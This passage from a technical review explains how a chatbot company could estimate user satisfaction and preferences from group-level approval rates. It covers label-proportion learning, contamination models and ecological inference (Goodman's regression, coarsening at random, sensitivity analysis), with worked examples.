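At even prior odds ($\pi=0.5$), a user who leaves without thanks is satisfied with probability $0.2/(0.2+0.7)$, or 22%, and a user who gives thanks is satisfied with probability $0.8/(0.8+0.3)$, or 73%.

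The prior strongly affects the estimate for each user. A user who leaves without thanks is satisfied with probability 53% in the high-satisfaction country, but only 7% in the low-satisfaction one. In this example, the logs don't change the best yes-or-no guess about anyone whose country is known. The 53% user is still more likely satisfied than not, while a user who gives thanks in the low-satisfaction country is satisfied with probability 40%, so "dissatisfied" remains the best guess. These guesses are wrong 20% of the time in each country, with or without the logs. The logs help more in a place without a survey, where the prior is set at even odds. Guessing from behaviour is then wrong 25% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing blindly.

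### When groups behave differently for other reasons

Now suppose that thanking a chatbot is purely a matter of custom. In the high-satisfaction country, 30% of users leave without thanks whether or not they are satisfied, and in the low-satisfaction country, 60% do. The company sees the same four numbers and calculates the same rates of 0.2 and 0.7, but within each country, leaving without thanks now carries no information about satisfaction. Among users who leave without thanks, 80% are satisfied in the high-satisfaction country, where the calculation gives 53%, and 20% are satisfied in the low-satisfaction country, where it gives 7%.

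The true relation can even run the other way:

| Share who leave without thanks | Satisfied users | Dissatisfied users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-satisfaction country | 35% | 10% | 30% |
| Low-satisfaction country | 80% | 55% | 60% |

Here satisfied users in both countries are more likely to leave without thanks, perhaps because they already have what they wanted. The company would treat their silence as dissatisfaction. It would be committing the ecological fallacy, even though its method appears to use individual data.

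Adding more countries only sometimes helps test the key assumption. If the assumption holds, the share who leave without thanks must follow the straight line $0.7-0.5\,p_g$, so a third country far from this line would refute it. An impossible solution would also refute it. For example, if 10% left without thanks in the high-satisfaction country and 90% in the low-satisfaction one, $w_0$ would have to exceed $w_1$ by 1.33, but two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. However, if custom led everyone in each country to leave without thanks with probability $0.7-0.5\,p_g$, whether satisfied or not, any number of countries would fit the model perfectly. This is plausible because people in countries where politeness is expected may both thank chatbots more and give kinder answers in satisfaction surveys.

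Wager and colleagues faced milder versions of this problem. They capped the weight of any one group at about 500 clicks, because a heavily visited site such as Facebook could have led the model to treat habits peculiar to that site as general signs of satisfaction. They also fitted two classes of search results separately. The behaviours are confidential, so the published results label them with invented shapes and colours. "Circular" clicks were more likely than other clicks to indicate satisfaction, and this difference was much larger in class A than in class B. Class A clicks were more likely than class B clicks to indicate satisfaction only when they were circular. If the two classes had shared the same $w_1$ and $w_0$, a difference in average satisfaction would have multiplied the odds of satisfaction by the same factor for every behaviour. So if the estimates are right, a circular click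 meant something different in the two classes, and pooling them would have violated the key assumption.

In *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier of handwritten digits on two unlabelled sets of 2,500 images with known class shares, then tested it on data in which they had changed the relation between image and class. It was right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on only 50 to 150 images per set from the new data was right 73% of the time.

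A natural difference between groups did much less harm in the same experiments. A classifier trained on health records of white non-Hispanic people predicted diabetes in other racial groups with 71% accuracy, and the team's method for adapting it did not improve that figure. This is encouraging, although risk factors for a disease probably vary less between groups than ways of expressing satisfaction do.

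### The cost of similar groups

Even if the key assumption holds, groups with similar satisfaction give imprecise answers. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the shares who show the behaviour in two groups with satisfaction $p_A>p_B$. Solving the two equations gives

$$w_1=\frac{(1-p_B)\,q_A-(1-p_A)\,q_B}{p_A-p_B}.$$

Dividing by the gap magnifies any sampling error in $q_A$ and $q_B$. If both have the same variance $s^2$, then

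$$\mathrm{Var}(w_1)=s^2\,\frac{(1-p_B)^2+(1-p_A)^2}{(p_A-p_B)^2}.$$

The fraction is 1.9 for groups at 80% and 20%, and 50.5 for groups at 55% and 45%, so the closer pair needs about 27 times as much data for the same precision. With logs from 1,000 users per country, the standard error of $w_1$ would be about 2 percentage points for the more distant pair and 11 for the closer pair. For the difference $w_1-w_0$, which shows whether the behaviour distinguishes the classes, the closer pair needs 36 times as much data.

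Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning*, prove a general version in which the gap magnifies the statistical error by at most a factor of $1/(p_A-p_B)$. They also trained classifiers to tell odd from even house numbers in photographs, using two unlabelled sets of images. Accuracy was 87% when the sets contained 20% and 80% odd numbers, and 58% when they contained 40% and 60%. On pictures of clothing, which the classifier separated more easily, the same change lowered accuracy only from 96% to 94%. Satisfaction is probably hard to separate, like the house numbers, because satisfied and dissatisfied users often do the same things.

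Errors in the known shares are a separate source of error in the estimates, and larger logs don't reduce it. If true satisfaction in the two countries were 70% and 30%, the same behaviour would imply $w_1=0.075$ and $w_0=0.825$. At even prior odds, a user who leaves without thanks would then have an 8% probability of being satisfied, not the 22% the company calculated. A survey answered mainly by people with strong opinions could easily be ten points off.

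### Three ways to fit the model

Real logs contain many groups and behaviours, and the known shares may be estimates. Wager and colleagues compared three ways of estimating $\rho(k)$, the probability that someone who shows behaviour $k$ is satisfied.

The direct approach copies each group's share onto its members as a soft label, so every user in an 80% group counts as 0.8 of a satisfied user and 0.2 of a dissatisfied one. If the two countries are equally large, a third of the users who leave without thanks come from the high-satisfaction country and two-thirds from the low-satisfaction one. The estimate is $\tfrac13(0.8)+\tfrac23(0.2)$, or 40%, well above the correct 22%. It is too high because the direct approach does not account for dissatisfied users in each country being more likely to leave without thanks. The approach would be exactly right if thanks depended only on a country's customs,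 since a user's behaviour would then give no information about satisfaction beyond what the country already gives.

The method of moments instead looks for values of $\rho(k)$ whose average over each group's members equals the group's known share. In the example this means

$$0.30\,\rho_{\text{leave}}+0.70\,\rho_{\text{thank}}=0.8,\qquad 0.60\,\rho_{\text{leave}}+0.40\,\rho_{\text{thank}}=0.2.$$

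The only solution gives a probability of satisfaction of −60% for users who leave without thanks and 140% for users who give thanks. These impossible values arise because the equations give each behaviour the same probability of satisfaction in both countries, whereas under the model a user who leaves without thanks is satisfied with probability 53% in one country and 7% in the other. Sampling error isn't the cause, because the figures are exact. Equations like these suit the opposite assumption, that satisfaction depends on the group only through visible features. *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adopts this assumption. It makes more sense for characteristics such as age, which people have before they use the chatbot, than for behaviour that results from their satisfaction.

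With more than two behaviours, the method of moments also has too few equations. Consider a matrix in which each row contains one group's behaviour shares. If the model is correct, every row is a blend of the same two lists, $w_1$ and $w_0$, so the matrix has rank two and any third row is a combination of two others. For 30 behaviours there are 30 unknown values of $\rho(k)$ but only two independent equations, however many groups the company has. The two-group calculation avoids this problem because it takes one behaviour at a time, with only two unknowns each time.

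When groups have few clicks, chance differences between their rows hide the shortage and make the equations appear to have a solution. Wager and colleagues point out that this noise acts like a ridge penalty, a standard technique for keeping estimates from becoming extreme. Adding clicks removes both the noise and the penalty, which explains their unexpected finding that the estimates got worse as each group grew.

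The remaining estimator, expectation–maximization (EM), did best in their tests. It first estimates $w_1$ and $w_0$ from the soft labels. It then applies Bayes' rule within each group to update the probability that each user is satisfied, re-estimates $w_1$ and $w_0$ from the new probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. In the example, the soft labels give $w_1=0.36$ and $w_0=0.54$. One round changes these to 0.30 and 0.60, and further rounds approach the correct 0.20 and 0.70.

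If the known shares are uncertain, EM can revise them too. Wager and colleagues used human annotators' ratings as noisy estimates of each search result's quality, and the algorithm balanced these against the behaviour it observed. In groups with many clicks, the behaviour outweighs the ratings, which then matter mainly as a starting point, and the algorithm becomes more like ordinary clustering. Wager and colleagues found that a good starting point was usually enough. But EM guarantees only a local optimum, so a poor starting point could still lead it to separate hurried users from leisurely ones. A company with trustworthy approval rates can avoid this by keeping the shares fixed, as Wager and colleagues did when applying the model to election results.

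### Training a classifier on contaminated groups

A company might prefer to train a neural network on raw logs instead of sorting behaviour into categories. *Learning from Label Proportions* (Scott and Zhang, 2020) provides a way to do this with mutual contamination models, which treat each group as a sample of one kind of user contaminated by some of the other. A share $\kappa^+$ of the high-satisfaction group is dissatisfied, and a share $\kappa^-$ of the low-satisfaction group is satisfied.

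A naive developer would label everyone in the high-satisfaction group "satisfied" and everyone in the other group "dissatisfied". Scott and Zhang start from the same labels but correct the loss function for the contamination. If $\ell_+$ is the loss a prediction would incur on a satisfied user, and $\ell_-$ the loss on a dissatisfied one, the corrected losses for the two groups are

$$\ell^{\kappa}_+=\frac{(1-\kappa^-)\,\ell_+-\kappa^-\,\ell_-}{1-\kappa^+-\kappa^-},\qquad \ell^{\kappa}_-=\frac{(1-\kappa^+)\,\ell_--\kappa^+\,\ell_+}{1-\kappa^+-\kappa^-}.$$

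In the example, both contamination rates are 0.2, so the loss for a member of the high-satisfaction group is $1.33\,\ell_+-0.33\,\ell_-$. The negative term cancels the contribution of the dissatisfied users in that group. Averaged over the two groups, the corrected loss equals the balanced loss, which uses the correct labels and weights satisfied and dissatisfied users equally.

We can check this with the rule "a user who leaves without thanks is dissatisfied", counting each mistake as a loss of 1. The corrected loss is 0.17 in the high-satisfaction country and 0.33 in the low-satisfaction one, which averages 0.25. The rule actually misclassifies 20% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied ones, which also averages 25%. A developer can therefore measure a classifier's error, and train to reduce it, without any individual labels.

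Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*, derive a similar correction for populations in which the classes aren't equally common. To apply it, the developer needs to know the satisfied share in each training group and in the population where they will use the classifier. The paper also proves that no such correction exists for a single unlabelled group, at least when the two classes are perfectly separable, so two groups are the minimum.

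Similar groups also lead to large weights in the corrected loss. For groups at 55% and 45%, the loss becomes $5.5\,\ell_+-4.5\,\ell_-$, a small difference between two large and noisy quantities. Because of the negative term, a flexible model such as a neural network can push the estimated loss below zero by memorising its training data, though a real loss is never negative. Kumagai and colleagues follow earlier work in taking the absolute value of each class's estimated loss, so that pushing it below zero doesn't reduce the training loss.

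With many groups, Scott and Zhang pair groups that have high shares with groups that have low ones, and weight each pair in proportion to the square of the gap between their shares. Small groups are hard to pair correctly. If two groups of eight users come from populations with 45% and 55% satisfaction, their observed order is reversed 26% of the time. Scott and Zhang therefore merge small groups into larger ones and prove that the resulting classifier approaches the best possible balanced error as the number of groups grows.

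A simpler method is to train a classifier so that the number of users it labels "satisfied" in each group matches the known share. Scott and Zhang give a counterexample in which half of all users are satisfied and satisfied users tend to score higher on some measure between 0 and 1. The best cutoff is 0.50, which labels 62.5% of users satisfied. Matching the known 50% moves the cutoff to about 0.62. This raises the error rate only from 37.5% to 38.2%, but more data would not remove the increase.

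### When the shares are unknown

Without the shares of satisfied users, many different answers fit the data. *Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification* (2021) assumes the shares are known, and notes that they cannot be estimated from unlabelled data without further assumptions. Suppose the company knows only that 30% of users leave without thanks in one country and 60% in the other, and that users in the 30% country are more satisfied. Any $w_1$ up to 0.30 fits these figures together with any $w_0$ of at least 0.60. If $w_1$ is exactly 0.30 and $w_0$ is exactly 0.60, everybody in the 30% country is satisfied and nobody in the 60% country is.

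Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, assume mutual irreducibility, meaning that neither class's distribution of behaviour is a mixture containing some of the other's. Some behaviour must therefore be almost certain proof of satisfaction, and some other behaviour almost certain proof of dissatisfaction. If we also know which group is more satisfied, only one solution remains, the one that makes the two classes as different as the data allow. They also prove that no other rule for choosing a solution works for every pair of distinct groups while treating the classes symmetrically and giving stable answers when the contamination changes slightly.

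The assumption is mathematically neat but can be false. In the example, it would force $w_1=0$ and $w_0=1$, meaning that nobody who leaves without thanks is satisfied and everybody who gives thanks is. The company would conclude that 70% and 40% of users are satisfied in the two countries, when the correct figures are 80% and 20%. The assumption worked better for images of handwritten 3s and 8s, many of which are unmistakable. Blanchard and colleagues estimated contamination rates of 13% and 26% for these images, when the true rates were 10% and 25%. A chatbot user who types an angry complaint is almost certainly dissatisfied, but equally clear evidence of satisfaction is harder to find, because people also say thank you out of politeness.

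An algorithm can also start from knowing which of two groups has the higher share. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) uses this order to assign provisional labels, keeps the examples that can be classified with confidence, and estimates the shares from those before training the final classifier. This presumably requires some examples to be easy to classify, much as mutual irreducibility does. The paper also reports that the method does not work well with badly estimated shares, so it still needs accurate ones.

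### What a chatbot company would need

Three conditions have to hold for a company to infer satisfaction from its logs and approval rates:

| Condition | For a chatbot | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| At least two groups with different known shares | Reliable approval rates for two or more deployments, preferably far apart | Many answers fit, or the estimates are very noisy |
| The same class behaviour in every group | Satisfied users act alike in every deployment, and so do dissatisfied users | The answer can be precise and wrong |
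| Behaviour that differs by class | Satisfied and dissatisfied users leave different traces in the log | The logs add nothing to the approval rates |

Most documented sources of averaged feedback lack the necessary logs, but a chatbot company can see whether users copied an answer, rephrased their question or gave up.

Identical class behaviour is the condition to worry about most, because deployments differ in their users, tasks and interfaces. For example, if copying counted as a sign of satisfaction, a product without a copy button would seem to have fewer satisfied users than it really does. The most direct check is to ask a few hundred users in each deployment whether they were satisfied, then compare satisfied users' behaviour across deployments and do the same for dissatisfied users. An easier remedy, in the spirit of Kumagai and colleagues, is to recalibrate in each new deployment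 using two small groups with known approval rates, although this still assumes that behaviour is consistent within the deployment.

If the conditions hold, the result could help train a reward model. Once the company knows that 20% of satisfied users and 70% of dissatisfied users leave without thanks, it could estimate approval for a response that nobody has rated. If half of the response's readers leave without thanks, then $0.7-0.5\,p=0.5$, where $p$ is the share who were satisfied, so $p$ is 40%. The company could train the reward model on this estimate as it would on a measured approval rate, but the estimate is still an average over everyone who saw the response.

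The method gives each user a probability of being satisfied, and users who behave alike get the same probability. If half of all users are satisfied, about 222 of every 1,000 who leave without thanks are satisfied, but the method assigns all 1,000 a probability of 22%. More detailed logs can divide these users further. If three behaviours were each as informative as leaving without thanks, and independent of one another given satisfaction, a user who showed all three would have about a 2% chance of being satisfied. If satisfied and dissatisfied users never behaved alike, the log would determine each user's satisfaction exactly.

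Even then the company would know only how one user felt about one response on one occasion, not what that user generally prefers. The Wager model has no term for stable differences between people. It treats every click on a search result as an independent draw with the same chance of satisfaction, so two clicks by one person count the same as clicks by two different people.

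## Conditions for recovering the average preference of people with given characteristics

Weakly supervised clustering uses what users do after they are satisfied or dissatisfied. Characteristics such as age and occupation precede that reaction, and a company may want to know the average rating that people who share them give a response, which is the conditional mean, $m(x)$. How hard this mean is to recover depends on whether the company can see each person's characteristics or only the make-up of each group, and on how people were grouped. Researchers developed the theory for advertising, elections and public health, not for reward models.

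### Matching the averages of random bags

Suppose a company knows the age of every user, and half of its users are older. A privacy system shuffles the users into bags of 100 and reports only each bag's approval rate. Most bags contain about 50 older users, but by chance some contain 45 and others 55. If 60% of older users and 40% of younger users approve, bags with 55 older users average 51% approval, and bags with 45 average 49%. With enough bags, the company can recover both rates from this small difference.

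The methods that compare high-satisfaction groups with low-satisfaction ones would fail on these data, as Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out, because every random bag comes from the same population. The usual alternative is proportion matching. The developer looks for a predictor $h(x)$ whose average over the members of each bag is close to the bag's approval rate. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions*, give an identity that shows when this works. Let $\bar h_g$ be the average prediction in a bag of size $k$, and $p$ the approval rate in the whole population. Then

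$$E\big[(\bar h_g-p_g)^2\big]=\frac{1}{k}\,E\big[(h(x)-y)^2\big]+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\big(E[h(x)]-p\big)^2.$$

The left side is the error in matching bag averages, which the company can measure. The first term on the right is the error in predicting individual answers, divided by $k$. The second compares the predictor's overall average with the true one. The conditional mean $m(x)$ has a smaller individual error than any other predictor, and its overall average is exactly $p$, so it minimises both terms. With unlimited random bags, a developer whose class of models includes $m(x)$ will therefore find it by matching averages.

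### What an average of 100 ratings is worth

For this purpose, the average of a random bag gives about as much information as one person's rating, however large the bag. In the example, differences in age make the expected number of approvals in a bag vary with a standard deviation of 1, while the unpredictable part of people's answers adds noise with a standard deviation of 4.9. The corresponding figures for a single user are 0.1 and 0.49, so the ratio of signal to noise is the same.

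Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove bounds that agree with this. They measure success by the regret $\beta$, which is how much larger a predictor's expected squared error is than that of the best model in the class. If the class contains $m(x)$, the number of people required is of order $k/\beta$, and otherwise it is of order $k/\beta^2$. For $\beta=0.01$, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| | Individual ratings ($k=1$) | Bags of 100 |
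|---|---|---|
| The class contains $m(x)$ | 100 people | 10,000 people in 100 bags |
| It does not | 10,000 people | 1,000,000 people in 10,000 bags |

When the class contains $m(x)$, a regret of 0.01 means that predicted approval rates are typically wrong by 10 percentage points. The omitted factors include one that grows with the number of candidate models, so a real company would need more people than the table shows. The table is useful mainly for showing the hundredfold ratio between the columns.

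In the hardest case, two candidate models predict the same overall approval rate and differ only in which people they predict will approve. Any method then needs data from more people as the bags get larger. Models that predict different overall rates are much easier to separate, because averaging within bags preserves the overall rate. If the predicted rates differ by 10 percentage points, about 100 people are enough, whatever the bag size. Bag averages can therefore give an accurate overall approval rate from relatively few people, but estimating differences between kinds of people can take many more.

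The linear bound is recent. *Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee of order $k^2/\beta^2$, which would require 100 million people in the bottom right cell. Its method covers any bounded loss, whereas the 2025 bounds apply only to squared error. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (Applebaum, Dick and colleagues, 2025) extends the better rates to many other losses, including log loss. Bradley–Terry training of reward models minimises a log loss, so a company with win rates for random bags of comparisons could in principle train on them with a similar amount of data.

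Applebaum and colleagues also treat labels with more than two values, such as star ratings. If the company receives the count of each rating in each bag, the regret bound often doesn't depend on the number of points on the scale. If it receives only the mean rating, the bound grows with the square of that number. A privacy system that publishes each bag's full distribution of ratings would therefore be much more useful for training than one that publishes means.

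### When the model class is too simple

Proportion matching can choose the less accurate model when none of the candidates is right. Suppose two-thirds of users are novices, half of whom approve, and one-third are experts, all of whom approve. A developer considers only two rules. The first predicts that all novices and no experts approve. Proportion matching chooses this rule because it gives the correct overall approval rate of two-thirds, even though it is wrong about two-thirds of users. The second rule predicts that all experts and no novices approve, and it is wrong about one-third of users.

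Overall approval is 67%. The worse rule predicts exactly 67% and the better one predicts 33%, so proportion matching favours the worse rule. In bags of 100, the worse rule has an expected squared error of 0.007, against 0.113 for the better rule. This happens because the identity multiplies individual error by $1/k$, so in large bags the comparison depends almost entirely on how closely each rule matches the overall average.

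Li and colleagues, who gave this counterexample, correct the method by solving the identity for the individual error. They multiply the matching error by $k$ and subtract $(k-1)(E[h(x)]-p)^2$. The two rules then score 2/3 and 1/3, their true error rates. Busa-Fekete and colleagues use a different correction whose variance doesn't grow with bag size. A large neural network can usually come close to $m(x)$, which may be why proportion matching often works well in practice without a correction. A developer who restricts a reward model to a few demographic variables has more reason to use one.

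### Why demographic and deployment groups are not random bags

All of these guarantees require people to be assigned to bags independently of their characteristics and answers. A company that already holds individual ratings could meet this condition by shuffling users before it discards the labels. Groups based on country, age or deployment generally don't meet it. In a deployment, for example, a customer chooses and configures a chatbot for a purpose, then gives it to its own employees or clients. Ma and colleagues raise the same objection about elections, where neighbours tend to vote alike, and about advertising, where platforms group people by fixed categories.

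Their own method relies on the weaker condition that answers depend on the bag only through people's visible characteristics. It also requires people's answers to be independent of one another given those characteristics. The weaker condition still fails if the same older user would approve more often in a well-configured deployment and the configuration is not among the characteristics.

Even when the condition holds, the data may not determine $m(x)$. If exactly half the users in every deployment are older, average approval is 50% whether older and younger users approve at 60% and 40%, at 50% and 50%, or at 40% and 60%. Ma and colleagues match the spread of the bag averages as well as their level. In bags of 100, the number of approvals has a standard deviation of 5.0 if both rates are 50% and 4.9 if they are 60% and 40%. Distinguishing these two cases would take thousands of bags, and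 the spread would still not show which age group has the higher rate. They prove that matching more features of the distribution can only narrow the set of solutions, and that the set always includes the true one if the model class does. They do not prove that the set shrinks to a single solution.

A chatbot company could easily have a profile of every user but approval rates only by deployment. Political scientists have the same problem when they combine individual voter files with precinct-level counts of secret ballots. McCartan and Kuriwaki note that identification results for such data remain limited. There is more theory for the case in which both characteristics and outcomes are known only at the group level.

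### Goodman's regression

When the analyst knows only the composition of each group, the starting point is again the accounting identity. With two age categories, it is

$$p_g=(1-s_g)\,m_{g,\text{young}}+s_g\,m_{g,\text{old}},$$

where $s_g$ is the share of older users in group $g$. The earlier calculation for novices and experts assumed that each rate is the same in every group. The sociologist and statistician Leo Goodman showed in the 1950s that the group averages then lie on a straight line in $s_g$. Its height at $s_g=0$ is the approval rate of younger users, and its height at $s_g=1$ is that of older users.

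Suppose 20% of the users in one deployment are older and 44% of all its users approve, while in another 60% are older and 52% approve. Approval rises by 8 points when the share of older users rises by 40 points, so the slope is 0.2. Extending the line through these two points to 0% and 100% older users gives approval rates of 40% for younger users and 60% for older ones.

But age might have no effect at all. If everybody in the first deployment approves with probability 44%, and everybody in the second with probability 52%, the data are the same. Political scientists call this the neighborhood model, because it assumes that people in the same place behave alike whatever category they belong to. The relation with age can even be the opposite of what the regression suggests:

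| | First deployment: younger, older | Second deployment: younger, older | Everyone: younger, older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman's regression | 40%, 60% | 40%, 60% | 40%, 60% |
| Neighborhood model | 44%, 44% | 52%, 52% | 47%, 50% |
| Older users approve less | 50%, 20% | 70%, 40% | 57%, 35% |

The last column assumes that the deployments are the same size. Under the neighborhood model, age makes no difference within either deployment, but older users as a whole approve slightly more often than younger ones because more of them use the second deployment. The conditional mean includes such differences because it describes how older users rate the chatbot, whatever the reason.

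*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* gives an example from the segregationist George Wallace's 1968 US presidential campaign. In North Carolina, Wallace did best in counties with many Black residents, so a naive regression would imply that Black voters supported him more than other voters did. But in a survey, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. White voters in North Carolina were more likely to support him where more Black people lived, which gave the regression line the wrong slope.

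### Coarsening at random

Goodman's regression can recover each group's average approval rate even when rates differ between deployments, as long as a deployment's rates have no systematic relation to its composition or size. For example, older users may approve at 50% in one deployment and 70% in another, provided their rate doesn't tend to be higher or lower where they make up a larger share of users. Political scientists call this condition coarsening completely at random. It is like random assignment in an experiment, with the share of older users as the treatment.

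It is usually implausible. McCartan and Kuriwaki point out that in a study of air pollution it would mean that poor people in Los Angeles and in rural Montana breathe equally dirty air on average. They replace it with a condition that has to hold only among groups that are alike in other known respects. If $Z_g$ stands for these covariates and $N_g$ for the size of the group, coarsening at random means

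$$E[m_{gx}\mid s_g,N_g,Z_g]=E[m_{gx}\mid Z_g].$$

For a chatbot, $Z_g$ might include the product version, the language and the kind of task. Among deployments that match on these, the number of older users should not help predict how either older or younger users rate the chatbot.

To see what the covariates can do, suppose that the first deployment uses a standard product and the second a customised one, and that the company has data from two more deployments of the same size:

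| Product | Older users | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20% | 44% |
| Standard | 50% | 44% |
| Customised | 30% | 52% |
| Customised | 60% | 52% |

A single line through all four points gives approval rates of 45% for younger users and 53% for older ones. But within each product, approval doesn't change with the share of older users. Controlling for the product therefore gives 44% for both age groups with the standard version and 52% for both with the customised one. Averaging these rates over the products each age group uses then gives 48% for younger users and 49% for older ones.

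This last step, averaging over the covariates, restores the group differences that they account for. In the example, older users still approve slightly more often overall because more of them have the customised product. The step therefore answers an old objection to covariates. According to *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, some scholars avoided them because US courts ask whether racial groups vote differently, whatever the reason, and controlling for income or education seemed to remove part of that difference.

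### Enough variation in composition

Controlling for covariates also leaves less information for estimating preferences. With only the two original deployments, controlling for the product would leave one deployment of each type, so the regression could not show how approval changes with age. Groups with the same covariates must still vary enough in composition, a condition called positivity. McCartan and Kuriwaki's formal version requires that, for any values of the covariates, every possible composition could occur, including groups made up entirely of one category.

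An analyst may therefore have to choose between an implausible assumption and an unstable estimate. For the 1968 election, a sensible analysis would compare counties where similar shares of the population were enslaved in 1860, but that share predicts the later Black population so well that the compared counties would differ little in their Black population. The same problem is likely with chatbots. If a company sells a simplified product mainly to customers with older users, product type is an obvious confounder but is also almost the same variable as age.

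Groups with similar compositions magnify small errors, just as groups with similar satisfaction do. In the original example, an error of 2 points in the difference between deployments becomes an error of 5 points in the estimated age gap, but it would become an error of 100 points if the shares of older users were 49% and 51%. Estimates of the gender gap in voting are unstable because almost every district has about as many women as men. Sampling error can produce impossible estimates, such as a negative approval rate, even when coarsening at random holds. If the estimates still fall outside the Duncan–Davis bounds with many groups, the assumption is probably false.

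### What linearity adds

Under coarsening at random, the expected average of a group has the form

$$E[p_g\mid s_g,Z_g]=\sum_x f_x(Z_g)\,s_{gx},$$

where $f_x(Z_g)$ is the expected rate among people with characteristic $x$ in groups with covariates $Z_g$. The functions $f_x$ can have any shape, but composition always enters linearly. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* draws practical advice from this. Analysts don't need to decide whether to square the share of older users or take its logarithm. They should multiply each covariate by each share, so that the product version can affect older and younger users differently, and fit a linear regression to the results.

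The formula also shows how much the established methods have in common. The best known, published by the political scientist Gary King in 1997, treats each group's rates as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0% and 100%. This prevents impossible estimates and often reduces error. But its basic form, like Goodman's regression, assumes that the rates are unrelated to composition, so it has the same bias when they are related. A more elaborate model therefore can't replace data on how deployments differ.

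Because these methods are forms of regression, a single unusual group can distort their estimates. In the reassessment's simulation of 20 precincts, about half the voters of one race supported a candidate, and a simple regression estimated 50.9%. Adding one precinct where voters of that race made up 90% of the total and all supported the candidate raised the true rate only to 53%, but put the estimate off by more than 40 points. Controlling for a variable that set this precinct apart brought the estimate back to 51%.

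A milder form of the problem may be common among chatbots, because a customer with mostly older users is likely to configure the product for them. Suppose younger users approve at 40% everywhere, while the rate among older users is $0.4+0.4\,s_g$. Older users then approve at 48% in a deployment where they make up 20% of users, and at 64% in one where they make up 60%. If the two deployments are the same size, the true overall rates are 40% for younger users and 60% for older ones, a gap of 20 points. Goodman's regression estimates 35% and 67%, a gap of 32 points. The reassessment found a similar exaggeration in real estimates of partisan differences between racial groups. Covariates are of limited use here because the share of older users is itself the source of the bias.

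### Testing the assumption and measuring its importance

Coarsening at random implies a straight line, so a curve is evidence against it. In the last example, approval in a deployment is $0.4+0.4\,s_g^2$, so a company with many deployments could detect the curve. McCartan and Kuriwaki test for this by adding curved terms to the regression and checking whether they improve the fit by more than chance would.

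The test has no power against violations that produce a straight line, as in the earlier example of countries with different customs of thanking. For instance, everyone in a deployment might approve with probability $0.4+0.2\,s_g$, whatever their age. McCartan and Kuriwaki warn that the test can also have low power against violations that bend the line, without the analyst knowing. In their simulations, it was less reliable with 50 groups than with more. A rejection also doesn't show how large the bias is. The data can sometimes refute the assumption but can never confirm it, which is why the reassessment can call it untestable even though a test exists.

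McCartan and Kuriwaki therefore recommend relying mainly on a sensitivity analysis, which asks how strong an unmeasured difference between groups would have to be to overturn the result. They imagine a variable $A$ that would make coarsening at random true if the analyst could control for it. Such a variable always exists in principle, because it can be defined as whatever makes the rates vary with composition. The bias from leaving it out satisfies

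$$|\text{bias}|\le \rho\,S\,C_\gamma\,C_\alpha.$$

Here $C_\gamma$ measures how much of the remaining variation in group averages $A$ explains, and $C_\alpha$ measures, very roughly, how much of the remaining variation in composition $A$ explains. The scale $S$ comes from the data and is larger when the regression has to extrapolate further. The correlation $\rho$ is at most 1, which is the worst case. A difference between deployments can do harm only if it both affects approval and is correlated with age.

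McCartan and Kuriwaki applied their method to 31,853 ZIP-code areas to estimate exposure to fine particles among people earning less than $20,000 a year. Estimated exposure was 2 micrograms per cubic metre higher for non-white than for white residents. An omitted variable that scored below about 3% on both measures of strength could not account for the whole difference, but a stronger one could. To judge whether such a variable is likely, they left out each known covariate in turn. An omitted variable as strong as education, poverty or population density would probably not have reversed the result, but one as strong as geographic location could have produced a bias of about 40 micrograms per cubic metre, twenty times the estimate.

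A company could do the same with approval rates by leaving out product version, then language, then type of task, and seeing how much the estimated age gap could change. This doesn't put an upper limit on the strength of unmeasured differences between deployments, but someone who trusts the estimate has to explain why none of them matters as much as, for example, product version.

### Rates within a single group

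Even if coarsening at random holds exactly, it determines only an average across groups. In the second deployment, 52% of all users approve and 60% are older. Even if 60% of older users approve overall, the approval rate among older users in that deployment could still be anything from 20% to 87%. Data from another deployment would not help, because that deployment has its own unknown rates.

McCartan and Kuriwaki construct confidence intervals for these local rates by assuming that groups with the same covariates have the same expected spread of rates, whatever their composition and size. The analyst can then start from the rates typical of similar groups and adjust them to match the group's reported average. The estimates are likely to be more accurate when the covariates explain more of the differences between groups. The intervals do not shrink to a point as the number of groups grows,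 because part of each group's departure from the typical rates remains unknown.

A company training one reward model for all its customers could use the overall rate for older users. To adapt the chatbot to one customer's older users, it would need the local rate, and the most direct way to get a precise figure would be to survey some of those users.

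## Proofs about recovering the mix of preference types

A 60% approval rate among older users does not show whether they have similar preferences. The mix of preference types in the group would show this, and researchers usually try to infer it by assuming a formula for how each person chooses. The formula limits what fraction of a population can choose each option, and with enough different observed fractions, only one mix may fit them all. Statisticians developed this theory for rankings, and economists developed it for consumer demand. Only a few recent papers apply it to language models.

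### Two types of user and five responses

Suppose a company has $n$ responses to a prompt and knows, for every pair, what share of users prefer each one. It assumes that there are two types of user, A and B, and that each type follows the Bradley–Terry model. Let $a_j=e^{r_A(j)}$, where $r_A(j)$ is type A's reward for response $j$, and define $b_j$ in the same way for type B. If type A makes up a share $\pi$ of users, the share who prefer $j$ to $k$ is

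$$p_{jk}=\pi\,\frac{a_j}{a_j+a_k}+(1-\pi)\,\frac{b_j}{b_j+b_k}.$$

Only the ratios among a type's values matter, so each type has $n-1$ unknowns. Adding $\pi$ makes $2n-1$ unknowns, and the pairs give $n(n-1)/2$ equations:

| Responses | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | 45 | 19 |

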